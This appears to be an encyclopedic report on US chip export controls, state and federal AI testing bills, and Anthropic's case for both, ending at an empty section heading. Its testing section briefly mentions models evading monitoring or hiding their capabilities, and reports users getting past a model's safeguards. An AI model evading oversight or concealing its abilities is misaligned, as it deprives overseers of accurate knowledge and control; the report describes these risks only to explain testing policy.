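# AI developers' positions on chip export controls and mandatory pre-release testing

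## How chip export controls and pre-release testing work

AI developers, the companies that train and release their own AI models, lobby the United States government on whether to keep advanced AI chips from reaching China and whether to require safety tests before a company releases a powerful model. Chip export controls forbid the sale of certain advanced chips, or of the machines that make them, to listed countries without a government licence. Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before customers or the public can use it. The United States has restricted AI chip sales to China since October 2022, while federal testing of models has mostly relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Companies disagree about both policies, often over details such as which chips a rule covers, what a licence requires, who runs a test and what happens after a bad result.

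### The chips and their makers

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training a model means adjusting those numbers, and running it, called inference, means using them to produce an answer. Both consist mainly of multiplying and adding huge tables of numbers. AI chips do this faster than ordinary processors because they perform many of the calculations at once. The best known are the graphics processing units of the American company Nvidia, which first made them for computer games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the company's turn towards AI to 2012, when researchers in Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise objects in photographs. The computing power that AI chips supply is called compute.

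Few firms can produce AI chips. Nvidia and its American rival AMD design chips and rely on other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. The factories depend on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, and the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for them. China's leading designer is Huawei, whose Ascend chips are made largely by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Export controls are practical only because a government with power over a handful of companies can control most of the world's supply.

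Two generations of Nvidia chip recur in the policy debate, Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. Hopper includes the H100 (2022), the H200 (2024) and the H20, which Nvidia slowed down so that it could sell the chip in China. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes the sales. Blackwell includes the B200 and B300.

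### What a licence is

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. It keeps a list of sensitive goods and an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that it regards as a risk. A company that wants to send a controlled chip to China applies to BIS, describing the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS decides together with other agencies.

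A licence requirement can be anything from a near-ban to a formality, depending largely on the standard of review. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from refusal and the applicant must persuade them otherwise. Case-by-case review has no default, and under a presumption of approval the applicant can expect a licence. A government can therefore open or close a market by changing the standard of review, without changing the list of controlled chips.

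US export controls also cover chips that never pass through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can control goods from a foreign factory if the factory relies on US technology, software or equipment, as TSMC's factories do. BIS can also impose controls without publishing a new rule, by telling a single company in an "is informed" letter that a particular product now needs a licence. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about exports to China.

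### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a figure called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on a manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the number of bits each number takes up in memory. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, typically about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this. If the result differs between number formats, the highest one counts. Data sheets often also advertise a "sparse" speed, which a chip reaches by skipping zeros, but the rule counts only the lower,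 "dense" speed.

The main control covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which equals 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, by Chiao, gives 148 trillion at 16 bits for the H20. *Chip Specifications*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 989 trillion for the H200, which has the same processor as the H100, and 2,250 trillion for the B200.

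| Chip | Trillion operations per second, 16-bit | TPP (speed × 16) | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | about half |
| H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 times |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 times |

Multiplying the 8-bit speeds that the Institute for Progress lists by 8 gives the same results, 2,368 for the H20 (296 × 8) and 15,832 for the H100 and H200 (1,979 × 8).

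The main control also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. This second threshold keeps buyers from getting around the limit with a larger number of small, efficient chips. The Institute for Progress puts the H100 and H200 at "almost 10x" the threshold, which is correct only if the threshold is 1,600 rather than 4,800. The 2023 rule also created a lower band, starting at 2,400 for chips of moderate density, in which an exporter could ship to China after notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for an objection. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was just below that band as well, and its density was low because Nvidia made it by cutting down a large processor.

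TPP measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic, which is usually what limits training. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, more often limits inference, and the H20 is much better at inference than its TPP suggests. TPP is also hard to compare across chip generations. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and Hopper chips cannot, so a Blackwell chip's TPP may include speed that a developer has no good way to use in training.

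### From the first controls to the H200

The controls of October 2022 covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified them on military grounds. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology serves defence modernisation. At that time the test also covered how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second in the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts that these chips were legal to sell to China and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS closed the gap by adopting total processing performance (TPP) and performance density as its measures, and Nvidia then announced the H20.

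BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips. The United States and 18 partner countries could have bought chips freely, most other countries would have faced caps on total computing power, and license applications for China, Russia and North Korea would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted the export of weights from the most advanced closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

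The same administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, then said three months later that it would grant licences. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* connects this reversal with the tariff dispute under way at the time. In August the administration approved sales on condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal obstacles: the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a federal statute bars BIS from charging for licences. Beijing raised security concerns about the H20 and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it.

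On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. This time the payment took the form of a tariff, which the government would collect as the chips passed through the United States on their way to China. The licensing terms followed on 15 January 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is inside both limits, while the B200, at 36,000, is well outside. To qualify, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

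- US customers will face no delay as a result, and production for China will not take factory capacity away from them;
- total exports of the product to China, measured in TPP, will not exceed half of what US customers have received;
- the chips are not for military use, and the buyer screens anyone who will use them remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has checked a sample from each shipment against the stated specifications.

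Shipments to China from third countries and sales to the overseas branches of Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Permission to export did not quickly lead to sales. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Licences came through in May, yet Kessler told Congress in July that very few chips had shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Part of the reason is China's own import licensing. The first deliveries under Chinese licences, to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August, and most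 of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China, a decision that AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) described as casting doubt on the whole arrangement. Any claim about whether the United States sells advanced chips to China therefore needs to give a date and distinguish licences from deliveries.

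### Testing a model before release

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model can do things that would cause serious harm. Testers concentrate on help with biological and chemical weapons, finding and exploiting flaws in software, and behaviour that could put a model beyond human control, such as evading monitoring or hiding what it can do. Some tests consist of questions written by specialists. In others, researchers give the model tools and a sealed-off computer network to break into, or compare how well beginners manage a task with and without its help.

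Testers examine both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They may measure its capabilities using a version without the usual refusals, then try to prompt the finished product into bypassing its safeguards. For example, HSF Kramer describes two Anthropic models from 2026, Mythos 5, which reportedly found security holes that human researchers had missed for decades, and Fable 5, which is essentially the same model with safeguards for public use. Reports that users could get past those safeguards led the Commerce Department to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 for some weeks in June. If testers get a model to do something, that proves it has the ability, but if they fail, they may only have missed the right approach.

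Developers do most of this testing themselves. Some also bring in outside assessors, such as the non-profit METR, or give early access to a government body. In the United States, that body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. CAISI developed through voluntary agreements with developers, without the power to demand access to a model or stop its release. Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute.

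Proposals for testing fall into four levels of strictness. The weakest is voluntary testing, where the developer decides whether to test, who gets access and what to do about the results. A White House order set up a federal review of this kind in June 2026. It gives the government up to 30 days with a new model but expressly creates no licence requirement. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is voluntary in practice, given how readily the government used export controls in the same month.

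Required disclosure goes further by legally obliging a developer to publish its safety procedures, or to report its test results and serious incidents, but the company still chooses which tests to run. A developer that tests poorly can comply as long as it discloses this, and the pressure to improve comes from customers, journalists and courts.

A mandatory testing law requires a model to be tested before it is released. The developer, a third party or the government may run the tests, depending on the law. A bad result may lead only to a report, or it may allow the government to go to court to block the release. Even then, the release goes ahead unless officials act.

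Under release approval, nobody may release a model until a government body permits it, much as a drug company must wait for a regulator before selling a new medicine. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, and a slow or understaffed agency delays a release by not deciding.

Two companies can therefore both honestly say that they "support testing" while wanting opposite things from Congress. One may give every new model to CAISI voluntarily but oppose any bill that would require it to. Another may want the law to bar the release of a model until an independent assessor has approved it. Understanding a company's position requires knowing which of the four steps it means by "testing", which models would be covered and who would test them.

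The step at which a rule applies matters more for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can repair a model's safeguards after release or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did when it cut off access to Fable 5. Once people have copied the weights, no one can recall them, and a user with modest skills can train the safeguards away. Supporters of strict rules conclude that open-weight models most need testing before release. Developers who publish weights reply that such rules would burden them most, and that a US law cannot stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model.

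### How companies press their case

Companies argue for these positions in public and in private, and some of the records they leave are more informative than others. Anyone may file a comment when BIS invites them on a rule, as it did in 2022, and these comments tend to be the most precise statements of what a company wants. Executives also testify before Congress, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did on 3 December 2026, and publish essays, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei has. Trade groups lobby on behalf of many firms. In September 2026 industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to drop a chip-tracking measure from the annual defence bill, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Such a letter is weaker evidence of any single member's position,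 because that member may have disagreed or paid little attention. Some companies draft bills and pass them to legislators, and some companies, executives and investors give money to political groups that support or oppose candidates. Federal lobbying reports show how much a company spends and which bills it discusses, but not which side it took. Executives' personal access to politicians leaves the least evidence, though it can matter a great deal. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), for example, describes the H200 arrangement as a deal between Huang and President Trump.

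## The laws and bills that developers are trying to shape

Lobbyists have been working on four federal bills on chips since 2025. The bills would write into statute controls that BIS now sets by regulation and can loosen as quickly as it imposes them. Their sponsors have tried to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The binding laws on testing so far come from California and New York, while federal policymakers are still debating a first national requirement.

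### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required companies that export AI chips to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. According to the findings printed in the Congressional Record (2025), demand far exceeds supply, American customers wait for months, and chips made for countries under a US arms embargo use up factory capacity that could serve those customers. The bill would have affected most AI developers only as chip customers, by giving them priority.

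A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) also contained a statement of policy that went well beyond giving American buyers priority. It called on the Commerce Department to deny export licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, the threshold of the existing main control, and to restrict exports of weaker chips only while American buyers were waiting for the same product.

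The Senate passed the measure, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on 18 December 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025). The BIS rule of January 2026 includes a weaker version of the measure, a no-delay condition that *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) traces to the GAIN AI Act. It is weaker because the seller vouches for its own supply and BIS can drop the condition without asking Congress.

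### The AI OVERWATCH Act

On the day Trump signed the 2025 defence bill, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a successor, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025). It would require a licence for every covered chip that goes to a company located in China or another listed country, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Chips for a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia would therefore need a licence too. BIS could not issue a general licence covering many sales at once.

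The bill covers a data-centre chip if its total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800, or if it reaches a lower figure with a high enough performance density. It also covers any data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. This would include the H20, which stays below the processing limits but has a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second.

At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send the application to two congressional committees, naming the buyer and the quantity. It would also have to certify that:

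- the licence contains enforceable means of keeping the chips from supporting the buyer's country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations;
- American buyers can get all the covered chips they want, and the supply of components such as high-bandwidth memory is sufficient;
- the sale will not reduce the American lead in total installed computing power.

Congress could then stop the sale by joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Khawam notes that the procedure comes from the law on arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval since the 1970s without ultimately blocking any sale. Review by Congress would help opponents of the sales by slowing licences down and exposing them to public argument, but judging by that record it would rarely prevent a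 sale.

The committee made the bill much stricter before approving it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. Khawam describes a new second tier for chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell products. BIS would have to refuse every licence, with no waiver, for these chips and for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that met the processing thresholds for covered chips. The second rule would prevent Nvidia from designing another H20. The bill would also have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI.

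By July the Senate had its own version, with a ban on Blackwell-class sales that would lapse after 18 months. *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item that the senator reposted, reports that negotiators had shortened the ban from two years. Banks, the bill's Senate sponsor, presented it as an extension of Trump's own policy, and his list of key provisions did not include the cancellation of existing licences. That was a fair description of the ban on Blackwell chips, because the January rule had already left them under a presumption of denial. The ban's immediate effect would be to stop the president from reversing that policy. If it took effect in December 2026, it would expire in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office.

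One part of the bill would let an American company that qualified as a "trusted United States person" ship covered chips without the usual licence to its own data centres in countries outside the restricted list. The company would have to keep control of the chips, meet security standards and submit to yearly audits or attestations. In the version Mast introduced, it would also have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. Khawam names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as likely beneficiaries, so the bill could help developers with large cloud businesses as well as restrict them.

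The bill as introduced has no penalty clause of its own, but it amends the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so for a $100 million shipment it would be $200 million.

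### The Chip Security Act

A licence controls only the first sale of a chip, while the Chip Security Act, which the Republican senator Tom Cotton leads in the Senate, addresses what happens to the chip afterwards. A text filed with the House Rules Committee in August 2025 would give the Commerce Department a year to require that covered chips have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before they are exported. According to Roll Call, the Senate bill would also require exporters to notify the government if they learned that a chip had been diverted from its intended location or tampered with.

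The 2025 text does not require a particular technology. One approach relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because congestion can delay a signal from a nearby chip. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is still near Singapore, but it cannot locate a missing one.

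A later text, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would require the department to choose mechanisms that are technically feasible, cost-effective and compatible with American technological leadership. The department would first have to consult companies in the supply chain and outside experts. These conditions would give industry a second chance to shape the requirement after Congress votes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026.

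Location checks do not address remote access. If a Chinese developer rents computing time in a Malaysian data centre, no hardware moves, and a location check would correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. This gap became important in the December negotiations.

### The MATCH Act

The third bill in the 2026 package concerns the machines that make chips. China can replace Nvidia's products only if companies such as SMIC make enough chips, and they still need equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States to do that. American rules already restrict much of this equipment, but allied countries still sell some machines and maintenance that Washington wants them to withhold. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the House bill in April 2026 with cosponsors from both parties, according to his office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls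 on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) gives the Commerce and State departments a timetable that starts on the day of enactment:

1. The departments begin talks with allied supplier countries at once. Within 60 days they give Congress a list of the machines and factories that the controls should cover.
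2. By day 90 they brief Congress on which allies have adopted matching controls and what incentives might persuade the others.
3. By day 150 Commerce bans sales of the listed American-made machines to China as a whole and cuts the listed Chinese factories off from American technology.
4. Also by day 150, the departments certify for each ally either that it has equivalent controls or that diplomacy has failed. Where it has failed, Commerce applies American controls to that country's exports.

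The departments could postpone the certification once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete steps. An allied government would have at most eight months to act before the United States imposed its own controls. If the ally later adopted equivalent controls, Commerce could lift the American ones.

The bill extends this power to foreign companies through a very broad definition. A Dutch or Japanese machine would come under American law if it had any American content or contained chips presumably made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine meets that definition. The restrictions cover servicing as well as sales, so machines already in the listed factories would lose outside maintenance. The countrywide ban exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China.

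The Dutch government has objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, Roll Call reports. Beijing has objected too. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covers its response when the three bills moved towards the Senate defence bill in July. The MATCH Act would place no duties on AI developers, but it would affect them by changing how many chips their Chinese competitors could buy from Huawei.

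### The fight over the 2027 defence bill

On 14 July 2026 Banks announced that the AI OVERWATCH Act had been included in the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027. The other two bills joined it in the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes that the senator in charge offers as a block. The same day, Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because they opposed its cost and the war with Iran. Their objections were unrelated to chips but delayed the three measures for months. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had got no further than the Armed Services Committee. During the delay, industry groups wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the package.

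Two disclosures in November changed the politics. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that BIS had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The total is close to the maximum that Khawam said in March the January rule would allow, nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, although the two figures count chips slightly differently. Few of these chips seem to have arrived. According to Roll Call, Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

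The other disclosure concerned Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that bought chips from Nvidia. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a federal indictment alleges Megaspeed helped divert sensitive AI technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Republicans who had left the issue to the White House began to promise legislation. By 24 November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) described a possible veto-proof majority. Cotton, who had long called for tighter controls, said that Megaspeed was "just the tip of the iceberg" and that remote access was a problem as well as smuggling.

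Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the two parties' leaders on the committee agreed closely. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that national security "was jeopardized" and demanded that Nvidia preserve its records. He cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said the main questions were how Huang had put security at risk for profit and why the government had let him. Senators also pressed Huang on whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. Scott described the hearing as the start of a search for facts, so the senators' accusations are not findings.

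The Business Times reports that Scott had approved the three bills for inclusion in the defence bill before the hearing began. His consent let negotiators add them. The allegations probably mattered more than anything Huang said in reply, and they advanced bills that committees had already approved by wide margins.

On 8 December the House published its final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which includes all three measures. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favours strict controls, says the bill bans exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The MATCH Act is weaker than the original, but still bans the use of American technology in several advanced tools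 that China can now buy. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, which would partly close the gap left by location checks. The requirement would apply to companies that rent out computing power, including developers that run cloud services.

On 9 December the House had yet to vote, and the bill still needed approval from the Senate and the president. Huang was due to appear before the House Intelligence Committee in a closed session the next day. The GAIN AI Act is a reason for caution because it too had passed a chamber before negotiators removed it, although this time the measures are in the final text.

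### California and New York

State legislators began with a bill that was stricter on testing than any law now in force. California's SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Ten thousand H100 chips running at their peak 16-bit speed would need about four months to perform that many operations, and real training runs are slower. The bill used compute, which chip controls restrict, to decide which developers it would bind.

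Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers would also have needed a way to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly audit by an outside firm. For violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

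SB 1047 falls under mandatory testing, between voluntary testing and release approval. Developers would have run the tests and judged the results themselves, without needing an official's approval to release a model. A company that judged wrongly could have been sued. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public false confidence, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting.

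A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

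SB 53 is a disclosure law. It prescribes no tests and lets a developer release a model regardless of test results. However, a large developer that breaks its own published framework violates the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that has promised to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons must therefore do so, though it may change that promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is low by industry standards. SB 1047 would have allowed ten times as much for a first serious violation involving a model with $100 million of training compute.

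New York softened its RAISE Act in a similar way, but within a single bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than SB 53's, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The main duties take effect on 1 January 2027.

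A federal law could still override, or pre-empt, these state laws. Trump and leading Republicans tried to put such a measure into the 2025 defence bill, but members of both parties opposed it and Congress left it out of the final text, as MeriTalk reported. The Senate had already kept it out of a tax and spending bill that July. Anyone proposing a federal testing law has to decide whether it will replace the state laws or add to them.

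### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which has sponsors from both parties, goes further beyond disclosure than any other federal bill. It would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Under SB 53, a developer must say whether outsiders examined its model, but it can lawfully answer "no". The FRONTIER Act would remove that option, making it roughly equivalent to mandatory testing and stricter than the state laws already enacted.

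The strictness of an audit requirement depends on what the audit covers, when it happens and who conducts it. An audit may examine the model itself, or only check that the company followed its own procedures. It does more to prevent harm if it happens before release, and it is less meaningful if the developer can choose a lenient auditor.

The bill had no clear path through Congress in September. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that the heads of AI companies suddenly appeared to agree with one another, but legislators did not. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of a "partnership" with the companies. The Senate Commerce Committee was negotiating a separate bipartisan measure, which Democrats and AI safety groups feared would let the industry police itself. Anthropic later circulated a draft bill of its own. In the meantime, the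 federal government relies on the White House's voluntary review of June 2026.

None of these measures requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. Even SB 1047 would have let the developer initially decide whether to release. Exporters, by contrast, already need a government licence before they can ship a controlled chip to China.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Main requirement | Status on 9 December 2026 |
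|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chip exporters | Serve US buyers before countries of concern | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Chip exporters and BIS | No Blackwell-class sales for 18 months; oversight by Congress of other licences | In the House's final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Chip exporters | Location checks and reports of diversion | In the House's final defence bill |
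| MATCH Act | Makers of chipmaking machines, US and allied | Matching controls on sales to China | In the House's final defence bill, softened |
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Mandatory testing; no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Disclosure of safety framework, risk assessments and incidents | In force since January 2026 |
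| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Disclosure; incident reports within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | The largest AI developers | Mandatory independent audits | Introduced in the House; not enacted |

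## Anthropic's case for both strict chip controls and mandatory testing

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wants the United States to tighten its chip controls and to require tests before anyone releases a powerful model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given the reasons in essays since January 2025, and the company has added policy papers and submissions to government. Put together, they form one argument:

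1. A country's compute limits how capable its AI models can be.
2. China cannot get enough compute without American and allied technology, so chip controls can keep democracies well ahead.
3. A long lead gives democracies time to make AI safe, whereas in a close race companies and governments drop precautions.
4. If testing is voluntary, some of the competing companies will not use that time well.
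5. The law should therefore deny China the chips and require developers to have their models tested.

Anthropic links chip controls and mandatory testing by claiming that a lead in AI allows more time for safety work. Without that claim, a person could still favour chip controls for military reasons while thinking AI perfectly safe, or favour testing while having no interest in China.

### Compute and the size of the lead

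In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) defended the claim about compute by arguing that cheaper training does not reduce the need for chips. He was writing in January 2025, just after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had come close to the best American models, in some respects, at lower cost, which many people took as a sign that chip controls had failed. He argued that developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, but they spend the saving on a more capable model. If two companies know the same techniques, the one with more chips therefore still builds the better model. He expected AI that outperforms almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. The United States and its allies would have such systems alone, at least for a time, unless China could get that many chips too.

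A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he added that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the decisive period for AI would very likely fall within those years. He concluded that there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" in the meantime (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China published in May, supports chip controls with forecasts from two analyses. One puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured in total processing performance. The other estimates that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The paper also cites Chinese executives who name the chip shortage as a chief constraint, including one who called the effect of American supplies "huge, really huge". Their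 statements are more credible because a Chinese company that hopes to buy American chips has little to gain from telling Washington how much those chips would help.

Anthropic rejects the common objection that chip scarcity forces Chinese engineers to invent better methods. It argues that researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a company with more chips can run more experiments. As AI models take over part of the research, extra compute should produce still more improvements.

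By Anthropic's own account, though, American models were only "at least several months ahead" in May. One might have expected such a large advantage in chips to produce a wider gap. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to two kinds of evasion. Chinese developers obtain restricted chips through smuggling and data centres abroad. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asia. Chinese developers also use distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic accuses them of collecting those outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The company believes the lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if governments closed both routes.

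This explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim about compute hard to test, because a narrow gap is taken as a sign of evasion and a wide one as a sign that the controls work. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* attacks the paper and Amodei's essays for treating such beliefs as beyond question.

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic asked for tighter chip export controls, including on the H20. By May 2026 it also wanted action against smuggling and the use of foreign data centres, tighter limits on chipmaking machines, more money for enforcement, and a law stating explicitly that distillation attacks are illegal. In June Amodei called the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills "a good first step". The House's final defence bill contains versions of both, along with a licence requirement for remote access to chips, so Congress is close to granting much of what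 Anthropic asked for on hardware.

### What the time is for

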